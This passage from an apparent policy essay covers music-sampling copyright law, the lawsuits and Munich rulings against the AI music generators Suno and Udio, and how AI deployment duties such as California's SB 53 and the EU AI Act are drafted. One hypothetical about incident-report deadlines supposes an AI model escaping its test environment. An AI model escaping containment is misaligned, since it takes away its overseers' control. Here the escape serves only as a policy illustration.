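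Under the American Copyright Act, an owner who registered the work in time can choose statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss. A court normally sets these between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, but the maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Releasing a song after the owner has refused a licence makes it easier to argue that the infringement was wilful. An owner who would have charged $2,000 for a licence can therefore threaten a claim many times larger.

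The most alarming example for record companies was *Bridgeport v. Justin Combs Publishing*, about an unlicensed sample of "Singing in the Morning" in the Notorious B.I.G.'s song "Ready to Die". The jury's award to the plaintiffs included $3.5 million in punitive damages. In 2007 the Sixth Circuit held that this sum was unconstitutionally excessive, and Cronin says the court reduced it to a tenth.

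Even a tenth of the award would be $350,000, more than twenty times the highest advance in McPherson LLP's range. Punitive damages are unusual in copyright cases, so the award shows the worst case rather than the likely one, but a cautious label will buy a licence to protect itself against the worst case. ACC Docket describes the rulings in *Grand Upright* and *Bridgeport v. Dimension Films* as hammers that owners could use in negotiations.

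### De La Soul's missing albums

De La Soul's 1989 debut, *3 Feet High and Rising*, has more than seventy samples. The Turtles, a sixties pop group, sued over one that nobody had cleared. According to The Music Network's *How using samples can bankrupt artists*, they demanded $2.5 million in 1991 and settled for a reported $1.7 million, a figure De La Soul dispute.

The samples that De La Soul had cleared caused trouble later. According to Sabbagh, the licences covered only vinyl and cassette, because nobody in 1989 was thinking about streaming. To put the early albums online, the group's label, Tommy Boy, needed new permission for dozens of samples at much higher prices, and missing even a small sample could lead to a lawsuit. Tommy Boy announced a digital release in 2019 and then postponed it indefinitely. The group and the label disagreed about who should pay for uncleared samples.

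The albums finally reached streaming services in 2023, after the music company Reservoir Media made a deal that settled the dispute. The group still had to re-record several songs without the original samples because some owners "couldn't or wouldn't clear them", according to Fordham IPLJ's *If We Want Good Music We Need to Let People Sample Freely* (2023). Mac Miller's 2014 mixtape *Faces* was also missing many of its samples when it reached streaming services in 2021.

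A strict rule is supposed to let people settle their legal position before they act. Under a strict rule on sampling, musicians know they need a licence, but a licence is a contract, and its terms can be as uncertain as a legal standard. De La Soul licensed many samples, yet fans could not stream the group's debut album until 34 years after its release.

For a later album, De La Soul also changed how they worked, recording three years of their own jam sessions and sampling those. Fans gave more than $600,000 to fund the album.

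### Whether replaying kept prices down

Norek found that licence fees varied with the stature of the artist and the label asking, and according to Drury's review, they depend on the popularity of the old track and the expected sales of the new one. These fees don't fit the prediction by the judges in *Bridgeport* that no owner could charge more than it would cost to record the same sound again, since a guitarist charges roughly the same fee to replay a part whoever releases the record. Owners seem to charge what the buyer can pay, which they couldn't do if replaying the part were a good substitute.

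Hank Shocklee, one of Public Enemy's producers, explained why replaying a part in the studio is often no substitute for sampling it. A finished record has been through compression, which evens out loud and quiet sounds, and equalization, which adjusts the balance of high and low ones, and a guitar sampled from it keeps both effects. In an interview quoted by Willey, he said that a guitar newly played in the studio "hits more like a pillow than a piece of wood". Shocklee wanted a particular recording, which only one company could license to him, and not just the riff, as the judges had assumed.

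It is harder to establish how much prices rose. McPherson LLP says early buyouts cost $500 to $1,000. In an interview excerpted in Boing Boing's *Public Enemy's history of copyright in hip hop* (2004), Shocklee remembered paying around $1,500 in the late 1980s, then $3,000, then as much as $7,500. By 2010, flat fees ranged from $2,500 to $20,000. Since $1,500 in 1989 was worth about $2,600 in 2010 dollars, the cheapest samples had hardly become more expensive. The increase came from higher fees at the top of the range and from the royalties and ownership shares that owners now also wanted.

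So the cost of a replay may have kept ordinary sounds cheap, but it did not cap the price of distinctive recordings.

ACC Docket attributes the higher prices to both *Grand Upright* and *Bridgeport*, and says the second ruling had the opposite effect from the one its judges expected. This is doubtful for *Bridgeport*, because the prices Norek collected in 2003, a year before the judges first announced their rule, were already close to those of 2010. The ruling didn't lower prices, but there is little sign that it raised them.

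### How caution becomes a legal requirement

The judges thought licensing was unlikely to stifle creativity, partly because many artists and record companies already bought licences "as a matter of course". But companies may buy licences the law doesn't require because they fear a lawsuit. Norek reported that the industry's practice in 2003 was to clear any sample an ordinary listener could recognise, even if it was legally trivial.

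James Gibson (2007), in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law*, explained how this kind of caution can change the law. The limits of copyright are unclear and the penalties for a wrong guess are severe, so companies that are unsure buy licences even when they would probably win in court. Courts count lost licence income against fair use, so each licence bought out of caution weakens later defendants' fair use claims. Schuster and colleagues blame this cycle for the state of fair use in sampling.

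Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred labels each want to use a sample and think the use has a 70% chance of being fair. Eighty buy a licence anyway. A later defendant then has to explain why it should pay nothing when most of the industry pays, and its lawyers put the chance of winning at only 50%. Some of the other twenty labels now start paying too. Each label made a sensible decision, but together their decisions expanded owners' rights without any legislator voting for it.

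The court's concern for Bridgeport's licence income in the "Atomic Dog" ruling fits this account well. Courts could avoid this circularity by ignoring fees that people pay only out of caution, but a judge can't easily tell those fees from necessary ones, because both look like evidence of a market.

The argument applies much less to the *de minimis* test, because whether an audience recognises 0.23 seconds of horns doesn't depend on how many labels pay for horn samples. A threshold test based on what listeners recognise is therefore less prone to this kind of drift than a balancing test based on markets. ACC Docket suggested that the "Vogue" ruling might encourage musicians to stop licensing minor samples. If they did, the custom of licensing them would weaken, and owners would have less evidence of a market in later cases.

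### Price lists that owners chose to join

The judges in *Bridgeport* also suggested that the industry could agree on a fixed schedule of fees. One of their footnotes quotes a 1993 article about clearinghouses that already licensed samples for their members at agreed prices. But ten years later, Norek's interviewees still described prices that depended on who wanted the licence, and the largest owners still negotiate case by case. These owners have little reason to give up charging a star more than a beginner. The judges also didn't mention that a price list agreed between competing labels could break antitrust law.

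Tracklib has a price list for its catalogue of recordings, whose owners have agreed in advance to sampling. It began by offering clearances from $50, and by 2024 it was selling a subscription that covers unlimited samples (Tracklib, 2024). This is far less than the thousands of dollars in the table above, and producers know before starting work that they can get permission.

Another marketplace, WAVS, sets terms that depend on a track's success. According to its *Royalty vs Royalty Free*, an independent musician can release a track containing one of its royalty-based samples without clearing the sample first. Clearance is required only if a major label distributes the track or it passes a million streams. The musician can then negotiate or accept standard terms, which depend on the type of licence and how many seconds the sample plays. A beginner therefore pays nothing for a song that attracts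 few listeners. The arrangement also avoids the problem in DiCola's model, because the price is settled before the producer has spent anything.

Kaplow's theory predicts fixed terms where similar cases come up often, and these catalogues partly confirm it. They work for owners who want many small sales, but the owner of a famous riff can usually earn more by negotiating. The catalogues also don't help a producer who already wants to sample a particular record, unless that record is in the catalogue.

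### Who gets paid and who is priced out

The case for licensing is that musicians deserve a share when someone else builds a hit on their playing. According to the *Bridgeport* opinion, studio musicians and their union favoured the strict rule. The judges quoted an article warning that sampling threatens session players, since a producer who samples a drummer doesn't need to hire one, and the drummer "is being replaced with himself". Corrado notes that artists have profited from royalties and from the attention sampling brings to their old records. Sampling helped bring George Clinton's out-of-print albums back into the shops.

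But the fee goes to whoever owns the copyright, and that often isn't the person who played. Clyde Stubblefield drummed on James Brown's "Funky Drummer", and Sabbagh cites a count of more than 1,300 songs that sample his drumming. Drury explains that Brown owned the song, so Stubblefield was paid only for his studio time. A stricter licensing rule would not have helped him, because he owned no rights that he could license. Clinton has spoken warmly of musicians who sample him, while Bridgeport, which owns the publishing rights to many of his songs, sued hundreds of them.

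Labels and publishers with large catalogues are the most certain to gain from sample licensing, along with the firms that handle the paperwork. Musicians who kept their rights, or whose contracts give them a share, also gain. Nobody knows how much of the licence money reaches performers, so nobody can say how well the system achieves what its defenders want.

It is much clearer that small and independent musicians lose. Norek writes that a record selling fewer than 10,000 copies almost never earns back the cost of clearing a sample. At the 21 cents a copy assumed earlier, a song that sells 10,000 copies brings in $2,100, and one short loop could cost that much for the recording alone. Many independent musicians never get a quote, because big labels and publishers often ignore requests from artists without a record deal. Willey adds that clearance depends on knowing the right person at the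 publisher, and that a stranger may wait months.

Well-known artists can struggle with sample costs too. The Detroit rapper Danny Brown released *Atrocity Exhibition* in 2016 to excellent reviews. Two years later he wrote on Twitter, "Never spend 70k on samples for an album that no one buys". At $1.95 an album, he would have needed to sell about 36,000 copies to cover the samples alone.

### Proposals to weaken the veto

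Several reformers want Congress to let musicians sample without first getting the owner's consent. Some favour a compulsory licence like the one for covers. Sabbagh says Congress considered such a licence for recordings in 1971. The proposals differ in how much sampling they would cover and in whether an owner could still block a song.

- Norek would limit the compulsory licence to samples of up to three seconds that matter musically. Samples too slight for someone who knows the original to identify easily would be free.
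- Sabbagh wants a wider licence, with a public database of song owners and software that pays them automatically.
- Willey would make samples of up to seven seconds free, whichever part of a recording they come from, with no payment for the recording or the composition.
- McLeod and DiCola discuss a "reverse liability rule", under which musicians could sample freely and an owner who wanted to block a song would have to pay the government a small fee.

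The proposals by Norek, Sabbagh and Willey would remove the owner's veto over the samples they cover. The reverse liability rule would keep the veto but make owners pay to use it, so a producer still couldn't be sure in advance of being able to release a song. Willey's proposal is the simplest and would turn the old myth that seven seconds are free to sample into law. It is also crude, because the most valuable part of a record often lasts less than seven seconds. A producer could use a famous vocal hook for free but would need a licence for eight seconds of background strings. Norek's proposal is less crude, but courts would have to decide which samples matter musically, which is close to the question the Sixth Circuit was trying to avoid.

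The main objection to a compulsory licence is that owners would lose the right to refuse. Some owners care about more than money, and a songwriter may not want her voice in a song whose message she hates. Willey finds that wish understandable but would override it for short samples. American law already allows covers without the songwriter's consent, although a cover can't change the song's fundamental character. A sampler usually changes everything around the sample, so the comparison with covers is weaker than the reformers suggest.

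A compulsory licence also wouldn't prevent stacking by itself. If the fee were eight cents a sample, the fees on the song with three samples would total 24 cents a copy, and the song would earn 21. Legislators would need to cap the total, for example at half of the song's income, and choose a formula for dividing it between the owners. The formula would have to settle whether a two-second shout counts for as much as a loop that runs through the whole song. Private marketplaces can settle this with a price list because owners who dislike the formula can stay out. Owners couldn't opt out of a compulsory licence, so they would all have a reason to fight over the formula. McLeod and DiCola doubted that the government and the competing parts of the music industry would ever agree on a reform. There is still no compulsory licence for samples, according to a WJLTA article on the delays to A$AP Rocky's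 album.

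## Imitation instead of copying, from replayed riffs to AI music generators

A producer who can't license a sample can often hire someone to play the part again. People respond to many narrow rules with this kind of avoidance, obeying the wording while keeping most of what lawmakers wanted to tax or stop. From 1696 to 1851, for example, England taxed houses by their number of windows, as a rough measure of the occupants' wealth. Some people lowered their tax by bricking up windows, though they were no poorer.

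A rule is easy to avoid when it covers one act but not a close substitute. If a duty on AI developers applies only above a fixed amount of computing power, some may stay just below it. In sampling, the act is copying recorded sounds, and the closest substitute is imitating them. Section 114(b) expressly allows imitation, so a producer who replays a riff is using an option that Congress provided.

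### Replaying as a trade

A producer who replays a riff usually still needs a composition licence, but has to persuade only one owner instead of two. If each owner agrees to 60% of requests and the two decide independently, a sampler gets both permissions 36% of the time, while a producer who replays the riff gets permission 60% of the time.

McLeish found interpolations in 60% of the 1993 rap hits she counted. Specialist studios, such as Scorccio and Replay Heaven in Britain, later began recreating particular records for clients. Hank Shocklee had complained that a newly played guitar lacks the punch of a finished record, and replay engineers try to close that gap by matching the original's effects and room sound as well as its notes. The Sixth Circuit predicted that the cost of a replay would limit what a label could charge for a sample, and this becomes more realistic as replays get closer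 to the original.

Engineers replaying a sample have to avoid using any of the original recording. In the Sixth Circuit, even an old drum loop hidden beneath a new one needs a licence. A replay that uses none of the original recording can decide a lawsuit, as it did for the album version of Ye's "Hurricane".

### The two steps in a music generator

Suno and Udio are American companies whose AI services turn a written request into a finished song, including the singing. Each company first trains a model by adjusting a large set of numbers until the software can produce convincing music. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026) explains that Suno trained on millions of complete recordings because a model can't learn from fragments how a song develops over several minutes. The software divides the recordings into segments of roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds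 and encodes features such as volume and timbre. The trained model then generates new audio for each request.

Training a music generator involves copying recordings, whereas a session guitarist learns from a record by listening to it, which doesn't copy it. Section 114(b) covers only the later step, in which the model produces new sounds, so it doesn't excuse the copying done in training. The table shows how American law treats each step.

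| Act | Recording copyright | Composition copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Copying recordings to train a model | Infringes unless it is fair use | Infringes unless it is fair use |
| Output that imitates a record's sound but has a new tune and words | Free under Section 114(b) | Free |
| Output that repeats an old tune in new sounds | Free under Section 114(b) | May infringe |
| Output that contains a piece of the old recording | May infringe | May infringe |

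Suno (2025) relied on this distinction in a court filing, arguing that none of its outputs contains "anything like a 'sample'" from the training recordings, so no output can infringe the copyright in those recordings, even if it sounds identical to one. That argument depends on how the software works, because a court might well treat an output as a copy if the model had stored part of a recording and played it back.

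### What the record companies claim

The major record companies sued Suno in Boston and Udio in New York in June 2024. Their case against Suno names 560 recordings and is about copying for training. In its September 2026 answer, Suno noted that the labels do not appear to allege that its outputs infringe, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*. By suing over the training, the labels avoid most of the difficulty Section 114(b) would cause them.

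Suno's main defence is fair use. It says any copying happened in a process "invisible to the public" and served to create a new, non-infringing product. It also pleads *de minimis* copying, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). This second defence looks weak, because Suno copied whole recordings, and anyone who heard the copies would recognise them.

The hardest part of the fair use argument is the effect on the market. In a second complaint against Udio, Sony Music (2026) argues that Udio designed its service to make replacements for human recordings. The labels also rely on market dilution, the theory that large numbers of generated songs can harm the market for existing music even if none of them copies an existing song. They cite a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of its daily uploads in July 2026.

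A generator company can reply that Congress allowed sound-alikes, so losing sales to them isn't a harm under copyright law. The labels can answer that allowing imitation didn't permit the copying that lets a generator easily produce millions of imitations. Two federal judges in California split on a similar question in June 2025, in cases about training on books. Judge Alsup, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, gave no weight to the competing works, comparing them to those of schoolchildren who have learned to write well. Judge Chhabria, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, thought such works could defeat a fair use defence by diluting the market, but the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of this. Both judges found the training itself to be fair use.

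The labels have also added a claim that doesn't depend on similarity between songs. YouTube hides the address of each media file behind a code that keeps changing, called a rolling cipher. Suno admits that it obtained training audio from YouTube with a downloading tool, YT-DLP. The labels say this broke a separate federal law against bypassing access controls. Suno replies that the law covers controls on access to a work, not controls on copying it, and its lawyers called the claim "a gambit to try to evade" fair use.

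The damages Suno could owe are very uncertain. After the labels gained access to Suno's training data, they tried to add 61,026 recordings to the case. Judge Saylor refused and suggested a separate suit, so Universal and Sony filed one over 60,202 recordings, as PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports. For those recordings, Suno would owe about $9 billion at the statutory maximum of $150,000 each, or about $12 million at $200 each, the minimum Suno says would apply to innocent infringement.

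### What American courts have decided

As of early December 2026, no American court had decided whether training a music generator is fair use. The parties in the first Suno case have until June 22, 2027 to ask for a ruling without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

Judge Hellerstein let the claims about YouTube continue in Sony's case against Udio in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026)), and Judge Saylor did the same in the Suno case that August. They decided only that the allegations were plausible. The evidence will determine whether the rolling cipher is an access control.

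The clearest ruling on imitation concerns speech. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sold recordings to Lovo through an online marketplace. They say Lovo assured them that the uses would be limited and private. According to their complaint, Lovo then sold artificial copies of their voices under invented names. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) treated the cloned voices and the use of the recordings in training as separate copyright claims.

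The court dismissed the claim over the clones. The law firm Fredrikson explains that a clone that only mimics a recording doesn't copy it under Section 114(b), even if the company trained the software on that recording. But the actors could still sue under a New York law against using a person's voice commercially without consent, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025). The ruling supports Suno's argument about outputs but doesn't help it defend the training copies.

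Suno made the same argument against Tony Justice, a country singer who is suing on behalf of independent musicians, but Judge Saylor let the claim over Suno's outputs continue in August 2026. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno*, the musicians had not identified any output that resembled their own songs. They offered about 100 outputs that resembled other people's songs, and the judge thought it plausible that Suno had also imitated the musicians' songs.

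This doesn't mean Section 114(b) has failed as a defence. Justice and the other plaintiffs own compositions as well as recordings, and the section doesn't protect anyone who copies a tune. A generated song that copies a tune can therefore infringe the composition, just as an unlicensed interpolation can.

### The Munich rulings

The German collecting society GEMA, which licenses music for composers, lyricists and publishers, sued Suno over six compositions, including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". On July 31, 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled largely in GEMA's favour.

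GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style, without describing the melody or harmony. They needed 176 identical prompts to get the disputed version of "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 for "Big in Japan". The other songs took between four and 14. The judges refused Suno's request for expert evidence, compared the music themselves and found the originals recognisable in the outputs.

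The judges concluded that the model had memorised the songs, meaning that it contained them in a reproducible form. An EU exception allows copying for text and data mining, the automated search for patterns, but the judges held that it doesn't cover storing the works themselves in a model. They also held that Suno had no lawful access to the recordings because it had bypassed YouTube's cipher.

The judges rejected a claim that Suno had made the songs available on demand, since a user who may need to prompt Suno 176 times can't get a song whenever they choose. But the judges held Suno responsible for the outputs under a broader right of communication to the public.

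The judges also applied American fair use law to Suno's training in the United States, and rejected the defence. They distinguished the California book cases because nobody in those cases had shown outputs that closely reproduced the books. On market harm, they reasoned that even one close copy per 176 prompts would matter on a service with 2.21 million visitors in a month. If each visitor entered one such prompt, that would produce about 12,600 copies. But GEMA's prompts contained the songs' lyrics, which most users presumably don't type in. The tests are good evidence that the model could reproduce the songs, but much weaker evidence of how often it did.

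The court ordered Suno to stop using the six works for training, even in the United States, and to stop offering, in Germany, the model that contains them. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) explains that the judges based their power over the American training on a law about collecting societies, so a record label couldn't rely on it. The ruling isn't final. *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) reports that Suno said the ruling rested on a "fundamental mischaracterization" of its technology and that the company might appeal.

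Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* describes an earlier ruling by the same Munich chamber, which found for GEMA in November 2025 in a case over ChatGPT and nine German song lyrics. OpenAI has appealed. Also in November 2025, the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store copies of its training pictures. The CJEU has also been asked about memorisation, in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google that was still pending in August 2026.

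### Licences before a ruling

Music companies began granting licenses to AI music generators before an American court had decided whether the generators needed them. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Suno a month later. By September 2026, Udio also had agreements with Warner, Merlin and Kobalt, and Suno had agreements with BMG and the distributor Believe.

Suno then replaced its old models with a new generation, v6. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026), Suno says it trained v6 from scratch without recordings from Universal or Sony. Warner chose which music to provide, and Suno shares revenue with the rights holders, who decide how to distribute the money.

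Record companies also responded to lawsuits in the early 1990s by buying licences while the law was unsettled. Courts later counted those licences against fair use, and Suno's new agreements could likewise hurt its defence of its old models. The effect may be weaker for AI, though, because both judges in the California book cases refused to count lost fees for training licences as market harm.

Session musicians, too, may again go unpaid. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner, alleging that they had licensed recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians who played on them (Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*). Clyde Stubblefield had the same problem when producers sampled his drumming.

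The agreements differ greatly from sample licences. A 1990s producer, one of thousands in the market, bought permission for two seconds of one record, while Suno and Udio are two large buyers that license whole catalogues. Usually nobody can identify a particular recording in a generated song, so there is no sample to price. Paying owners a share of revenue also avoids royalty stacking. If a company pays out 20% of its income, the owners can argue over how to divide it, but their demands can't add up to 115%, as they can for a song with three samples.

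The parties most likely to be left out have also changed. Small musicians who wanted to sample couldn't afford licences or get an answer from the owners. Suno, which reported annual revenue of $300 million in February 2026, can afford them. Now small owners have trouble getting a deal, and Justice alleged in the original complaint that the labels' lawsuits had shut out independent artists. Some may get deals through distributors such as Believe.

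A label that controls the training data can also demand licence terms that restrict imitation in ways copyright doesn't. Udio follows Universal's "walled garden" model, in which users can't download songs or release them elsewhere. Suno allows downloads but limits them to 20 a month on its cheaper paid plan and 60 on the more expensive one.

### Telling a useful substitute from an evasion

Whether avoidance defeats a rule depends on what the rule is for. Switching to a substitute is evasion if the loss lawmakers wanted to prevent still happens. But if the loss disappears or becomes much smaller, the rule has worked, even though nobody bought a licence.

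In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial, but her agent refused. The agency, which had permission to use the song, hired one of her former backing singers and asked her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The imitation did not infringe the copyright in Midler's recording. If that copyright is meant to stop people from using a label's studio work for free, re-recording the song was consistent with its purpose, because the agency paid for its own session. But Midler had refused to sing in the commercial, and people who heard it thought she was singing. In 1988 the Ninth Circuit held that she could sue under California law for the deliberate imitation of a widely known voice to sell a product. This separate rule addressed the agency's attempt to get around her refusal, while copyright law still allowed people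 to imitate recordings.

Suno's move to v6 is harder to judge. Suppose the purpose of requiring a licence is to make AI companies pay for the recordings their models learn from. Training a model from scratch on licensed music meets that purpose, but training it on songs generated by an older, unlicensed model does not, because the new model learns indirectly from the unlicensed recordings without copying any of them.

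Universal and Sony allege that Suno found an indirect way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Suno says the user data in v6 consists of people's preferences between pairs of generated songs, not audio. But if the older models generated those songs, the preferences still depend partly on the unlicensed recordings used to train those models. Training a version of v6 without the preference data would show how much that data contributes to the model's quality. If this version were nearly as good, most of v6's quality would come from the licensed music and new engineering, and v6 would be a real substitute.

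## How AI deployment duties are written today

Lawmakers regulating AI companies have the same choice between rules and standards that courts had with music sampling, and most of the laws they have passed mix the two. The table gives the status of the main duties as of December 2026, because several changed during the year and two well-known standards were removed before anyone had to comply with them.

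| Duty | Form | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: safety duties above 10^26 training operations, with more above $500 million in revenue | Fixed lines | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 53: report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Fixed deadline | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act: banned practices | Mostly fixed | In force since February 2025, with two bans added from December 2, 2026 |
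| EU AI Act: systemic risk presumed above 10^25 training operations | Rebuttable presumption | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act: requirements for high-risk systems | Standards, with technical detail to follow | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act: "reasonable care" | Standard | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado's SB 26-189: notices, explanations and records | Mostly fixed | Due to start January 1, 2027 |
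| New York's RAISE Act: no release that creates an "unreasonable risk" | Standard | Removed before it took effect |
| RAISE Act as amended: published safety information and incident reports | Mostly fixed | Due to start January 1, 2027 |

### Fixed lines and the judgements inside them

California's *SB 53* covers "frontier models", the largest general-purpose models. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the threshold is computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication), counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow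 a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

The revenue threshold spares small firms, but a laboratory with rich investors and no product could train the most capable model in the world and still owe only the lighter duties.

The length of a reporting deadline is a bright-line rule, but deciding when to start counting takes judgement, and the company makes that judgement first. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), California allows 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die, while the New York act signed in December 2025 allowed 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident happened. Suppose an engineer notices strange network traffic on March 3, and an internal review concludes on March 20 that a model had escaped its test environment. The New York report is due on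 March 23. The California report is due on March 18 if the engineer's suspicion counts as discovery, and on April 4 if only the review's conclusion does.

SB 53 also sets a numerical threshold for catastrophe of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Anyone can count deaths afterwards, but a developer writing its framework has to estimate beforehand whether a model could contribute to them, and the statute can't settle that estimate.

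The EU AI Act's banned practices vary in the same way. The Act bans building face recognition databases by "untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage", and a company knows whether it is doing that. It also bans manipulating people in ways reasonably likely to cause them "significant harm", but a company can only guess how likely that harm is. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments in July 2026 added new prohibited categories. The list now has ten entries.

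### The argument over counting operations

For the usual kind of language model, the number of operations used in training is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU's line and less than half of California's.

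*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the best-known defence of such lines. More computing power tends to produce more capable models, which can do more damage. A developer can also estimate how much computing power a model will need before training starts, and an outsider can check the figure against the chips and time used. Suppose a company rents 50,000 chips for $2 an hour each, and each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second. Reaching 10^26 operations takes 58 days and costs about $140 million, so developers who can't spend that much fall below the line. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold only to select models for closer scrutiny. Tests of what a model can do would then determine the safeguards.

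*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the link between computing power and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for compute thresholds to work well. Small models keep overtaking older, larger ones because developers find better data and methods. Companies can also use distillation, which means training a small model on text written by a large one. For a model with 20 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.2 × 10^24 floating-point operations, about an eighth of the EU's threshold, regardless of what the model learned from a larger one. The formula also leaves out the computing power a finished model uses when it is given longer to work on a question.

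Hooker's examples are strong evidence against treating training compute as a measure of danger. They are a weaker objection to Heim and Koessler's use of it as an initial filter, which can be crude as long as someone then examines the models it flags. But a distilled model that falls below the threshold may never be examined.

Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year. Hooker also favours moving thresholds. But a developer would then need to know what its competitors had trained in order to know its own duties, which loses much of the appeal of a fixed number.

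In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) favour regulating companies rather than models, and suggest a trigger such as a company's annual spending on AI research. That trigger would cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales, and would apply regardless of how a company divided its computing power between training runs. It would miss a small firm that distils a dangerous model cheaply.

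### The EU's presumption

The EU lets either the provider or the regulator contest its compute threshold when it fits a model poorly. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue in the notification that the model "exceptionally" doesn't present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the presumption stands.

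The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers factors such as training data quality and number of users, and it can change the threshold as technology changes.

Suppose one company spends 2 × 10^25 operations on a badly designed training run, and the resulting model does no better on tests than models a tenth of its size. The company can use those results to argue against the presumption. Another company distils an excellent model with 5 × 10^24 operations. It has no extra duties at first, but the Commission can impose them. The presumption therefore lets officials correct errors in both directions, while most developers can still tell from one number whether the extra duties apply. A developer just below the threshold faces some uncertainty, because it can't treat the threshold as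 a guarantee.

A provider that crosses the line mostly faces more standards. It must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", keep the model adequately secure and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, makes the reporting duty more definite by setting deadlines of between two and 15 days, depending on the type of harm.

### Two standards that nobody had to obey

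Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It covered systems that help decide, for example, who gets a job or a loan. A company that followed the act's listed steps was presumed to have used reasonable care unless the state could show otherwise.

The governor and other leaders called for changes to the Colorado AI Act as soon as it became law, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The legislature tried twice to reform it, failed, and delayed it from February to June 2026. After a company sued in federal court, the state's attorney general said he wouldn't enforce the act that summer, Lowenstein Sandler reports. On May 14, 2026, the governor signed its replacement, SB 26-189. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed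 and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

Colorado's new law drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments, and allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. A company must tell people before it uses an automated tool on them, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days and keep records for three years, Particle News reports. But the law applies only where the tool "materially influences" the decision, and people can ask for corrections where that is "commercially reasonable". Both phrases are standards, as the duty of care was, but each is narrower.

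Colorado's new AI law no longer imposes internal governance requirements, but *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), from the law firm Goodwin, predicts that businesses will use governance frameworks "to demonstrate reasonable care".

New York's RAISE Act originally barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 removed the ban on risky releases and the requirement for a yearly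 outside audit, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). They also replaced a threshold of $100 million in training costs with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, according to Fisher Phillips.

The governor's objection that the ban was vague was fair. A developer can't tell from the word "unreasonable" whether a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster is too high. But the ban was also the part of the act that could have stopped a dangerous release, since a developer can comply with every remaining disclosure duty and still release the model.

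Open-ended duties may come back at the federal level. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI firms and let the government block unsafe models. A House draft that June would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). After the November elections, Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to survive but thought a federal standard was possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

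### Whether principles should come first

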